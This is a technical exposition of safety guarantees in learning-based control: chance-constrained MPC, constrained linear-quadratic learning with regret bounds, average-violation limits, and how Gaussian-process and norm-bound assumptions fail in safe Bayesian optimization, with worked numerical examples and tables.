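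A robust controller that allowed for the largest noise in the samples found no feasible plan in any of the three tasks. With 100 runs, the difference between 5% and 10% is weak evidence, but the prediction test used 100,000 trajectories for each of these two systems. A more serious concern is that Ao and colleagues estimated some of the noise scales from 5,000 samples. A finite sample can miss the rare, large values that contribute heavily to a sub-Gaussian scale.

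Unbounded noise also makes hard input limits difficult to enforce. In the running example, the backup controller u = −1.1x respects |u| ≤ 0.2 only while |x| ≤ 0.18, and Gaussian noise will eventually push the state beyond that range. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) describes the inability to handle such limits as a general weakness of stochastic control with unbounded noise. Köhler and Zeilinger do enforce them, because their controller applies the planned input without adding a correction proportional to the real state's deviation from the nominal one. Their certificate therefore relies on the system's own damping to reduce that deviation.

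The 2025 paper also notes that the control problem has no solution above a certain required probability. If the best available controller leaves the state with a standard deviation of 0.5 around a target 1 below the limit, no margin can raise the probability above 97.7% without moving the target.

### Learning a linear system under chance constraints

Köhler and Zeilinger, Liu and colleagues, and Ao and colleagues all assume that the designer knows the dynamics. Hutchinson and colleagues drop this assumption for linear systems,

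xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where the controller has to learn the matrices A and B during a single run. The noise is Gaussian with a known covariance, and the cost is quadratic in the state and input, a setting known as the linear-quadratic regulator. Each limit on the state or input must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step, so the constraint is pointwise.

They measure performance by regret, the extra cost over T steps compared with the best stable linear controller that knows A and B and obeys the same constraints. Their method's regret is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even without constraints. Earlier work on systems with several states had reached T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million steps would incur an extra cost of 1,000 at the new rate and 10,000 at the old one.

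In 2019, Sarah Dean and colleagues showed how to learn a controller while respecting constraints, but their method improved the controller only after learning had finished. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) improved the controller during the run and obtained the T^(2/3) rate. Benjamin Schiffer and Lucas Janson reached √T in 2025 for systems with one state and one input. All three methods assumed bounded noise and enforced the constraints for every possible noise sequence. The method of Hutchinson and colleagues is faster and allows unbounded noise, but its safety guarantee is weaker. With δ = 5%, a run of 10,000 steps may violate a limit 500 times on average.

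Their method chooses a target covariance Σ for the state and input together and derives the control rule from it. If the system has settled around zero, a linear limit vᵀz ≤ b on the combined state and input z holds with probability 1 − δ exactly when

vᵀΣv ≤ b²/q²

where q is the Gaussian quantile, 1.64 for δ = 5%. The chance constraint is therefore linear in Σ, and an optimizer can handle it efficiently. After an initial period of random inputs, the controller proceeds in phases:

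1. It finds the cheapest covariance that satisfies the limits and that the system could produce, given the uncertainty about A and B. This choice is optimistic, because it resolves the uncertainty in favour of low cost.
2. It estimates the covariance under a controller that the designer already knows to be safe.
3. It mixes the two, giving the optimistic covariance the largest share for which the limits still hold after adding an allowance for estimation error.
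4. It moves the target gradually towards this mixture. A new phase starts when the determinant of the data matrix V has doubled.

For example, with b = 1 and δ = 5%, the variance in the constrained direction may be at most 0.37. Suppose the safe controller produces a variance of 0.20, the optimistic controller produces 0.36, and the allowance is 0.05. The optimistic share is then 75%, since 0.20 + 0.75 · 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.37. As data accumulate, the allowance shrinks and the share can grow.

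The controller does not use its newest data, so that the state is exactly Gaussian given the older data. This delay only needs to grow with the logarithm of T, because the effect of a disturbance on a stable system decays exponentially. If the effect shrinks by 10% per step, less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after 88 steps.

Hutchinson and colleagues also reserve a share ω of δ for the chance that the older data lead to a control rule with too little room for noise. They require, with probability at least 1 − ω over the older data,

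mean + q(1 − δ + ω) · standard deviation ≤ b

where q(p) is the p-quantile of a standard Gaussian, and the mean and standard deviation of vᵀz are those given the older data. With δ = 5% and ω = 1%, the margin uses the 96% quantile, so it is 1.75 standard deviations instead of 1.64. The theorem uses a much smaller value, ω = δ/(6T). For 10,000 steps this is less than one in a million, so the margin hardly changes. The smaller ω widens the confidence set instead, but only logarithmically.

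The theorem assumes a known controller that satisfies all the constraints with a margin. It also requires T to be large enough, and its constants are far from practical. Even with the most favourable values of the other quantities, the formula for the initial period of random inputs gives more than a million steps, or over a day at ten steps per second.

### Limiting the average rate of violations

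For some systems, the share of time spent violating a constraint matters more than the probability of violating it at any one moment. A European standard for buildings, for example, allows indoor conditions to be outside the comfort range 5% of the time. Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, guarantee such a limit for linear systems with known dynamics. The designer needs to know a bounded set that contains the disturbances, but not their distribution.

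Let vₜ be 1 if the state violates its limits at step t and 0 otherwise, and let α be the allowed average. The controller keeps a running balance:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + η(α − vₜ)

where η is a positive constant. Each safe step adds ηα to the balance, and each violation subtracts η(1 − α). Adding up the changes gives

average violation rate up to step t = α + (α₀ − αₜ)/(ηt)

so the average stays at or below α as long as the balance never falls below its starting value. To ensure this, the controller checks whether it can afford another violation. If it can't, it chooses an input that keeps the next state within the limits for every disturbance in the bounded set. With α = 5%, 19 safe steps pay for one violation. A controller that starts at the minimum balance therefore cannot violate its limits before step 20, and from then on the average never exceeds 5%. If it starts with a higher balance, only the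 long-run average is certain to stay within 5%.

While the balance is high, the controller can plan with a smaller set of likely disturbances. Shi and Jones estimate this set by conformal prediction, which determines its size by ranking past prediction errors. A poor estimate may worsen performance but can't break the guarantee, because the balance and the bounded set ensure it. An earlier method by Milan Korda and colleagues (2012) required knowing the disturbance distribution, and one by Frauke Oldewurtel and colleagues (2013) covered only a special class of linear systems.

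Unlike a chance constraint, this limit holds with certainty, but only because the disturbances are bounded. Under Gaussian noise, the controller could not rule out a violation at the next step, however low its balance. The pointwise methods can still limit how often violations occur in the long run. If every step has a violation probability of at most 5% and the violations settle into a statistically steady pattern, the long-run fraction of steps with a violation is also at most 5% with probability one. Over any finite period, the fraction may be higher.

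## If every assumption holds, what does a 95% guarantee still leave open?

Even if every assumption behind a joint guarantee with δ = 5% holds, an operator still needs to know what the 95% is averaged over, whether the same robots fail repeatedly, and how much harm the failures cause.

### Probability over noise or over systems

In the self-normalized bound, the true dynamics g are fixed and only the noise is random, as Fiedler and colleagues emphasize for their version. Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis (2019) adds that an adversary could even choose g, as long as its RKHS norm stays within the assumed limit. The guarantee is therefore frequentist, meaning that it holds for each such system separately. If the same robot learned from scratch many times, with new noise each time, at least 95% of its runs would be safe.

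A 95% guarantee describes the learning procedure, not a particular run whose data are already known. In the running example, x⁺ = ax + u + w, the designer knows that |a| ≤ 1.5. Suppose that very unlucky noise leads to the interval 1.70 ± 0.161. The whole interval lies above 1.5, so it misses the true a, even though the procedure produces intervals that contain a at least 95% of the time. Less extreme data also make some runs more trustworthy than others, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular run's interval is correct given its data.

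A Bayesian guarantee gives a probability conditional on the observed data. It treats the system as a random draw from a prior distribution, such as a Gaussian process, and updates that distribution with the data. But its 95% is an average over systems, and the probability that the guarantee holds can be much lower for an unusual system. Suppose payload weights are Gaussian with a known average and a standard deviation of 1 kg, and a robot weighs its payload once, with Gaussian error of the same standard deviation. The Bayesian estimate lies halfway between the average and the reading, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 kg to each side. The interval contains the true weight 95% of the time over all payloads, but only 41% of the time for payloads 3 kg heavier than average.

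The two kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse. Scampicchio and colleagues write the kernel bounds from the bandit literature as probabilities under the Gaussian process posterior, including the one by Fiedler and colleagues, who take g as fixed. For kernels with infinitely many features, the underlying assumptions are incompatible, because a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one, so no finite B limits its norm. Lew and colleagues' guarantee combines both kinds, because its probability covers the random choice of payload as well as the noise.

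*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses the Bayesian kind while the robot is running. The controller tracks the probability that its safety guarantee is valid, applies a safety action when this probability falls too low, and lets learning resume when it recovers. Calculating the probability for a whole region was impractical because the numerical method could handle only about 25 points. The framework also includes a faster local check with a weaker guarantee.

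### A guarantee from simulated batches

*Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (Bradford, Imsland and colleagues, 2020) gives a Bayesian guarantee for batch processes. Its example is a simulated reactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The controller sets the light and the nitrate inflow every 20 hours for ten days. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 mg/L, and two other limits apply. The joint chance constraint allows a 10% probability that any of the three limits is violated during the batch.

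Most of the work takes place before the batch starts:

1. The designer fits a Gaussian process to between 50 and 100 noisy data points.
2. A computer draws 1,000 functions from it and simulates a whole batch with each, including the controller's reactions.
3. The share of simulations without a violation gives an estimate of the probability of a safe batch, and a standard formula turns it into a lower bound with 99% confidence.
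4. The designer adjusts the safety margins and repeats the simulations, for up to 16 rounds, to bring the lower bound to 90%.

The result has two probability levels. The 90% is the probability of safety given the randomness in the plant and its noise, and the 99% is the confidence given the random draw of 1,000 simulations. To certify 90% with 99% confidence, about 922 of the simulations must be safe. The proof also requires the plant to follow exactly the distribution identified with the Gaussian process, as Scampicchio and colleagues note. They add that each initial condition requires a new, computationally demanding design.

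The confidence could be below 99%, because Bradford and colleagues accept a design if the lower bound reaches 90% in any of the 16 rounds. For two of their six controllers, the bound was 89% in the last round. An inadequate design has up to a 1% chance of passing each round by luck, so its chance of passing at least one of the 16 could reach 16%. Requiring about 930 safe simulations instead of 922 would bring that maximum back to 1%.

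The 90% is also an average over all the plants possible under the Gaussian process. It could mean that every plant fails in 10% of its batches or that a tenth of the plants fail in every batch, which are very different risks for a company that owns one plant.

### Why failures cluster

Model error persists from step to step, so a run in which the confidence set excludes the true parameters may violate its constraints repeatedly. Suppose the controller in the running example stops learning and aims for its certified set-point of 0.789, but the true a is 0.2 above the estimate, when the confidence set allows at most 0.161. The state then fluctuates around 0.986. If the noise is +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability, every positive value soon pushes the state past the limit of 1, so the controller violates its constraint in half of all steps for as long as it runs.

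A controller that keeps learning can recover after its confidence set excludes the true model, because new data pull the estimate towards the truth. Intersecting successive confidence sets helps to keep the planning problem feasible, but once the intersection has excluded the true model, no later update can readmit it. If the intersection becomes empty, the designer at least knows that the event E has failed.

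If each of the 100 robots in a fleet learns independently with δ = 5%, the expected number of failures is at most five. If each robot's risk is exactly 5%, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one fails and about a 6% chance that nine or more do. If the robots are identical and share one model learned from one data set, the expected number is still five, but there may be a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that they all fail together.

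Failures can also concentrate on particular systems. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that tune a machine's settings by trial and error, trying only settings that a confidence band certifies as safe. They generated 100 functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether a band with the common choice β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the band failed to do so in 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had the same failure rate, the standard deviation would be only about 45, so a few functions must have accounted for a large share of the failures. A valid frequentist bound prevents such high failure rates because it limits the rate to δ for each function separately.

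### Relearning at a new site

Within one run, δ covers any number of model updates. It also covers new tasks, as long as the dynamics stay the same and the planner keeps using the same confidence set. A robot that carries the same payload to a second goal doesn't need a new δ. If it picks up a different payload or moves to a floor with different friction, it has to learn a new g, and the new confidence set can also fail.

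With δ = 5% at each of 20 sites, the chance of a failure at one or more of them can reach 64% if the sites are independent, and 100% in the worst case. To keep the total at 5%, the designer can allow 0.25% per site. In the running example, this widens the interval from ±0.161 to ±0.181 and lowers the certified set-point from 0.79 to 0.77.

The number of sites doesn't have to be known in advance. If site k's share is δ/(k(k + 1)), the shares never add up to more than δ. The 20th site's share is then about 0.012%, and its interval is still only ±0.197.

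### How severe a violation can be

A joint chance constraint counts every violation equally, regardless of size. In the phycocyanin reactor, controllers without safety margins exceeded the nitrate limit by up to 50 mg/L, or about 6%, but an excess of 1 mg/L would count the same under the constraint.

Fiedler and colleagues distinguish crashes that destroy a robot, or errors that harm a patient, from crashes that only spoil an experiment. A few spoiled experiments may be acceptable in exchange for bolder exploration and a better controller. In *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020) argue that for safety-critical systems, keeping the probability of a violation below a preset level is not enough. Their controller first minimizes this probability and only then optimizes its other objectives.

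Sometimes a self-normalized bound can also limit the size of a violation, because the designer can evaluate it at several values of δ for the same data. In the running example, the interval for δ = 0.01% is ±0.198. At a set-point of 0.789, the state then stays below

(0.789 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.198) ≈ 1.05

The probability that the state ever exceeds 1 is at most 5%, and the probability that it ever exceeds 1.05 is at most 0.01%. This calculation works because the linear model remains valid beyond the limit, which would not be true if the limit were a wall.

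A second layer of protection can limit the damage where a failure would be catastrophic. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) recommends combining its method with physical interlocks, emergency shutdown or model-based safety filters, because confidence intervals certify safety only with high probability.

### What test runs can show

The true failure rate is often far below δ. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) generated 50 functions with 10,000 data sets each, and their confidence band contained the function every time, even with δ = 10%. In the 2024 study, a tuning algorithm with a valid bound and δ = 1% had no safety violations in 10,000 runs on one function. But the researchers gave the algorithm the function's true RKHS norm, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) warns that an invalid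 bound on the norm can cause significant violations.

The running example shows where some of this slack comes from. The ridge regression penalty shifts the estimate by at most 0.004, but the general formula includes 0.075 for this shift. The bound must also hold at all times, while a short run has few steps at which it could fail. If the states were fixed in advance and the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, the interval of ±0.161 would extend more than six standard errors from the estimate. At that one moment, it would miss the true value of a in fewer than one in a billion runs. Even when a confidence set misses the true value, the run may still be safe, because the planner also allows for the worst noise at every step.

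Confirming a low failure rate by testing takes many runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of no violations in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is about 5.8%. Fifty runs without a violation therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 6%, which isn't enough to confirm a 95% guarantee. Bradford and colleagues use the same statistics to evaluate their simulations. The table gives the number of violation-free runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level.

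| Failure rate | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single violation raises the requirement for 5% from 59 runs to 93.

These numbers apply to the guarantee only if the robot learns from scratch in every run, because the probability is taken over the data it learns from. Running one trained model for a thousand hours tests only one data set. That test is still useful to someone who will operate only that robot, but it provides little evidence of how often the learning procedure fails.

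A frequentist guarantee must hold for every function within the norm limit, but an experiment covers only the functions its designers generate. Fiedler and colleagues warned in 2021 that the method used to generate test functions can favour certain shapes and so give a misleading picture of a bound.

### What the theorem takes as given outside the learned model

Most of the proofs assume that the controller knows the current state exactly. Berkenkamp assumes this throughout the thesis, and Bradford and colleagues assume it for their reactor, although they note that a state estimator could be included in the simulations. In the running example, a position error of up to 0.02 shifts the next state through the feedback by up to 1.1 · 0.02 = 0.022, which the planner would have to add to its margin. The position error also causes errors in the features φ, which are assumed known in the self-normalized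 bound.

The constraint set X must also be correct. If a drone's map omits a power line, the drone can hit the line while satisfying every constraint in the theorem.

The constraints usually apply only at the time steps. A drone that flies at 5 m/s and plans in steps of 0.1 seconds moves half a metre between checks, so it could hit a thin pole between them without violating X. If 5 m/s is a firm speed limit, every point on the drone's path is within 0.25 m of a checked position, and an extra safety margin of that size covers the path between checks. In the phycocyanin reactor the checks are 20 hours apart, and the chance constraint does not limit the nitrate level in between.

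Finally, the controller must have a safe input ready when the next step begins. The reactor's optimizer took between 48 and 135 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with 20 hours but could be too long for a fast robot. Scampicchio and colleagues identify the derivatives of the Gaussian process as a major bottleneck, and report that many applications save time by enforcing the limits only on the predicted mean, ignoring its uncertainty. A stored safe plan can cover for a late or failed optimization, but only if the computer switches to it in time and the motors carry it out.

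## What happens when the assumptions behind the bound are wrong?

A joint guarantee depends on the inequality P(E) ≥ 1 − δ. The proof of this inequality relies on the designer's choice of noise scale, features or kernel, and limit S or B on the size of the unknown function. It also assumes that the dynamics never change. If any of these inputs or assumptions is too optimistic, plans still pass every check, but the confidence set may miss the true model far more often than δ allows. Koller and colleagues say that their safety constraints are only as reliable as their statistical model. Overly cautious inputs, such as too large a noise scale, reduce performance but not safety.

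### Twice the assumed noise

In the running example, x⁺ = ax + u + w, the designer assumed a noise scale of σ = 0.05 and obtained the interval a = â ± 0.161 with δ = 5%. If the true scale is 0.1, the noise part of β doubles from 0.173 to 0.346, and the interval with a 95% guarantee widens to ±0.248. The general formula then gives the original ±0.161 only for δ of about 4.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

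Replacing the formula's loose allowance for the ridge penalty with the actual maximum of 0.004 recovers part of the guarantee, and ±0.161 then holds with a probability of at least about 86%. The interval would probably hold more often than that in practice. If the states were fixed in advance and the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, it would miss the true value of a in fewer than 0.2% of runs at that moment. But this improvement would come from slack in the bound, which varies from one system to another.

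The wrong noise scale also affects the planner, which allowed for disturbances of at most 0.05. If disturbances can reach 0.1, the set-point of 0.789 keeps the state below 1 only if a − â is at most 0.111. Correcting both errors lowers the certified set-point to 0.65.

Data can reveal a mistake of this size, because the differences between measurements and predictions show how strong the noise is. 100 such differences are enough to estimate the standard deviation of Gaussian noise to within about 7%. Rare, large disturbances are harder to detect. If the noise is zero in 99% of steps, there is a 37% chance that 100 steps contain no disturbance. Data can also disprove a hard limit, though they can never confirm one. For example, at x = 0.2, the original assumptions allow a prediction error of at most 0.05 + 0.161 · 0.2 ≈ 0.082, so an error of 0.1 there proves that at least one assumption is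 false.

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) point out that the noise variance λ² in the Gaussian process formulas does not have to match the real noise for the bound to hold. A poor choice of λ only makes the band wider than necessary, while too small a σ makes it invalid.

### Missing features and changing dynamics

Suppose a slight slope pushes the system by −0.03 at every step, and the model has no feature for a constant push. If the state stays near 0.79, the regression absorbs the push into its estimate of a, which is then off by about 0.03/0.79 ≈ 0.038. An interval of ±0.161 is wide enough to cover this error, but more data shrink the interval without removing the error. After roughly 600 steps near the set-point, the interval is ±0.018 and no longer contains a, so a safety certificate based on it is false.

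The model predicts well at the set-point, so measurements there cannot reveal the mistake. It would show up at x = 0, where the model predicts no movement but the system drifts.

A designer who knows that the error of the features is at most ε can correct the bound by adding ε√n to β, where n is the number of measurements. This is sufficient by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, it widens the interval from ±0.018 to about ±0.056. More data at the same set-point does not reduce the additional 0.038.

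The dynamics can also change over time. Scampicchio and colleagues mention that mechanical stress can alter the model of a robot arm. Suppose a rises by 0.1 after the squared states have added up to 400. The interval of ±0.018 no longer contains a, and new measurements have to outweigh the old ones while the interval keeps shrinking. At a set-point of 0.79, the interval takes about 18,000 more steps to contain a again, or half an hour at ten steps per second, even if the noise cancels out. A controller that intersects its successive confidence sets would never recover. Discarding old data speeds up recovery but keeps the interval wide, and a guarantee would still require a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change.

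### What data reveal about the norm and the kernel

In the example, setting the limit S on |a| too low would do little harm. Even if |a| were 3 instead of 1.5, the ridge penalty would shift the estimate by less than 0.008. The norm bound B in a kernel model matters more, because the controller also relies on B where it has no data. Far from all measurements, σₙ is close to 1 and the band extends little more than B on each side. If the true norm is four times B, the function can lie far outside the band in the places the controller would explore.

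Data can show that the norm bound B is too small but not that it is large enough. The true function's norm is at least the smallest norm of any function that passes through a finite set of noise-free measurements. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) starts from this lower bound. The true norm can be much larger, because a narrow bump between two data points raises the norm without changing any measurement.

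The kernel's length-scale, which sets how quickly the function can vary, raises a similar problem. With the squared-exponential kernel, the same function has a larger norm under a shorter length-scale. If the true length-scale is c times the assumed one and g has d inputs, B may have to grow by a factor of up to c^(d/2). For c = 2.5, this upper limit is about 1.6 with one input and about 16 with six. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) overlook this increase when they argue that it is safe to assume too short a length-scale because this allows more sharply varying functions, and state that the bound then holds without change.

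Engineers usually choose the length-scale by maximizing the likelihood of the data. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that the result can be unreliable, because the optimization has local optima and depends on its starting point. The proof of the bound also no longer applies, because it requires a kernel fixed in advance. The controller in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* refits its kernel after every batch. This is a sensible way to improve predictions when data are scarce, but the self-normalized bound does not cover it. Fiedler and colleagues described how to account for such fitting as an important open question.

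### Experiments with the wrong length-scale

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested their confidence band on 50 functions defined on the interval from −1 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 2. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 50 randomly placed measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. A data set counted as a failure if the band missed the function at any of 1,000 grid points. There were no failures with the correct kernel. They then repeated the test with the wrong length-scale.

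The band still never failed when the functions had a length-scale of 0.5 and the regression assumed 0.2, which is the harmless direction. In the harmful direction, the functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the regression assumed 0.5:

| δ | Failures allowed per function | β with length-scale 0.2 | β with length-scale 0.5 | Functions with too many failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
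| 1% | 100 | 4.45 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 4.88 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

The wrong kernel made β smaller because it was for a smoother function, and measurements of a smoother function carry less information. Reducing δ, the permitted failure probability, from 10% to 0.01% did not solve the problem, because it widened the band by only about 20%.

The experiment detected these failures with only one of two ways of generating the functions. Fiedler and colleagues found none in the harmful setting when they used the usual method, which adds up kernel functions centred at random points with random weights. The failures in the table appeared only when they combined functions from an orthonormal basis of the kernel's function space, which produced curves with sharper turns. Both methods yield functions with the same norm, and a valid bound has to cover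 them all, so an engineer who tested with only the usual method would have approved a band that fails.

They also proved a bound that holds when the true kernel differs from the assumed one by at most ε for every pair of inputs. It computes β with a larger noise variance, increases the Gaussian process variance, and adds an offset that grows with the size of the measured values. In the harmful setting, this wider band contained every function in every data set.

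The band's average width, however, was about 95, which is uninformative because a norm of 2 already confines each function to between −2 and 2. The test was hard, since the two kernels differ by up to 0.59 on a scale where the maximum is 1. But even when the kernel is exactly right (ε = 0), the formula does not reduce to the original bound. With a single measurement of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, it still adds an offset of about 2.7 at the measured point. The theorem shows that a guarantee can still hold when the kernel is wrong, but a planner would need a much tighter version.

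### Constant factors and softened constraints

Koller and colleagues set β to a constant 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative. If the regression uses the true noise scale as λ, no choice of B would justify this constant at δ = 5%, because the noise part of β is at least √(2 log 20) ≈ 2.45 even before the first measurement, and B is added to it. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of in the SafeOpt family of safe tuning algorithms also used a heuristic for β, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

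Such constants work for some functions. In the 2021 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues lowered β step by step from its theoretical value to 2. With a Matérn kernel, the band still contained every function, but with the squared-exponential kernel, failures near β = 2 were far more frequent than the permitted 1%, particularly for functions with sharper turns. The valid values of β in these experiments were between 4 and 5, so a valid band would have been little more than twice as wide as the usual heuristic band. This comparison assumes that the designer knows the function's norm.

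The 2026 batch-process controller also departs from the theory by turning selected chance constraints into penalties. It does this because, with little data and tight limits, the constraints sometimes left the optimizer with no feasible plan. Its designers state that they can no longer guarantee the penalized constraints at the desired confidence.

In tests on a simulated polymerization reactor whose temperature had to stay within 2 °C of 90 °C, the controller kept within its limits in all 20 simulations of the first batch when the goal was to maximize production. Over all batches, its violations were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of a version that constrained only the predicted mean. The penalties helped, but they provide no probability that an operator could rely on. A stored safe plan could also have handled the infeasible steps, but it requires a backup controller and a terminal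 safe set.

### The case against norm bounds

Designers can avoid the shortcut of using constant factors, since computable bounds exist. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) argue that the norm bound B is a deeper problem. They know of no realistic case in which an engineer could turn knowledge about a machine into a number for B, even though the RKHS norm can be expressed in many ways, for example as an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation. In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had hoped that knowledge of the application would supply such a number, and left the method to future work.

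An engineer cannot choose B by trial and error either, because the safety requirement applies from the first step. A run that shows that B is too small may already have damaged the machine.

To measure the consequences, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. They also tested their own algorithm, LoSBO, which doesn't use B for safety. For runs with a computed β, the target failure probability was at most 1%. Performance is the value of the best setting found, scaled from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the optimum.

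| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With B four times too small, the average failure rate was still below 1%, but one function led to unsafe runs 13% of the time. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for that function too, so a tester who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the guarantee held.

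Choosing a very large B to be safe does not work well either. When B was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never started because the band was too wide to certify any new setting. Fiedler and colleagues add that without a way to relate B to the machine, an engineer can't tell which values are large. They conclude that safety should not depend on B when a single failure is unacceptable.

These experiments covered tuning, where each trial is a complete run of the machine, not MPC. The criticism also applies to kernel-based MPC because it uses the same band and the same B. It is weaker for models with a few physical parameters, such as a payload's mass, because an engineer can often state a credible limit for them.

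Their experiments on length-scales are harder to interpret because two of the reported figures conflict. With a length-scale four times too long, they report unsafe runs in 12.57% of all cases but in only 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. When they assumed a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel, with the correct length-scale, the algorithms behaved much as before. They suspect that the length-scale matters more than the type of kernel.

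### Limits on slope

LoSBO replaces B with a known limit L on how fast the function can change (a Lipschitz constant) and a hard limit E on the noise. Suppose a trial at setting x gives the measurement y, and a safe setting must have a value of at least h. The algorithm may then try x′ if

y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L per unit of distance between x and x′. If both limits are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

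SafeOpt already required L, so LoSBO drops one assumption and adds only the noise limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from trials would be circular, since those trials would already have to be safe. LoSBO has no proof that it explores well, and its designers suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases, although they never observed this. In their tests, they set E to twice the noise limit. With E equal to the noise limit, a safe setting near the threshold could produce a reading below the threshold and trigger a needless emergency stop.

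For learning dynamics, slope limits often give very conservative bounds. In the running example L would be 1.5, so a measurement at x = 0.5 determines g at x = 0.9 only to within 0.05 + 1.5 · 0.4 = 0.65, while the linear confidence set gives about 0.145. To get within 0.1 everywhere between −1 and 1, the controller would need about 30 evenly spaced measurements. With three inputs, the same spacing would take about 27,000. Wenzel and colleagues also object that slope limits have to be worked out case by case and that using them means giving up much of the theory available for kernels.

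### Limits on the size or energy of the noise

Other bounds keep the kernel and change the assumption about noise. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) cite one by Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020) that requires a hard noise limit, but it still needs B. Without any noise, the error at a point z is at most

P(z) · √(B² − ‖s‖²)

where s is the smallest-norm function through the data and P(z) measures how far z is from the data, much as σₙ does. If B = 10 and s already has a norm of 8, the factor is 6 instead of 10. The data thus compensate for part of a generous B, but they cannot correct one that is too small.

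A designer can also limit the total energy of the noise, requiring w₀² + … + wₜ₋₁² ≤ Γ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then guarantees that √(WₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Wₜ) ≤ Γ. The noise may have any distribution and any average, and its values may depend on one another, so this bound also covers a constant push that the model omits. In the running example, 100 steps with |w| ≤ 0.05 give Γ = 0.5, and the interval doubles to ±0.325. If the noise continues at the same strength, Γ grows like the square root of the number of steps and the interval stops shrinking. An energy limit is therefore better suited to disturbances that die out, such as a load swaying after its crane stops, than to permanent ones.

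### Estimating the norm from data

Several recent methods try to estimate B. Wenzel and colleagues measure the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smallest-norm function through each set of points. These norms rise towards the true one. For smooth enough functions, the remaining gap shrinks with the grid spacing in a known way, so the method fits a curve and uses its limit as the estimate. For example, if the squared norm is 3, 3.5 and 3.75 as the spacing halves, the curve levels off at 4, which gives a norm of 2. A second version estimates an upper bound on the norm from the differences between successive grids.

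The method requires noise-free measurements that are safe to take. This is realistic when a computer evaluates a known but slow control law to build a faster approximation, but not when a robot measures its own motion, because every reading is noisy. The theory also requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel demands, and it covers Matérn and similar kernels but not the squared-exponential kernel. If the function lies outside the kernel's function space, the computed norms grow without limit. Wenzel and colleagues consider this easy to detect, though with finitely many grids it can be hard to distinguish from slow convergence. For the same reason, the extrapolated norm is reliable only if the grids are fine enough for the predicted pattern to hold.

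*PACSBO* (2024) works with noisy data. It trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms, then uses the network to predict the real function's norm from the learned model and the density of the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) generates random functions and uses their norms to compute a value that exceeds the true norm with a stated probability. Its proof assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution.

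That is a strong assumption, because the designer chooses how to generate the random functions, and the real function may not resemble them. In the 2021 experiments, two ways of generating functions with the same kernel and norm led to opposite conclusions about the same band. A generator that favours gentle curves could similarly lead to a B that is too small for a machine whose friction changes abruptly.

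### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require a kernel or a norm. It ranks past prediction errors on data not used to train the model. With 99 such errors and δ = 5%, the 95th smallest is the limit for the next error. This limit holds with probability at least 95% for any error distribution, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Scampicchio and colleagues list the approach among the promising alternatives for Gaussian process MPC and note that it is fast to compute.

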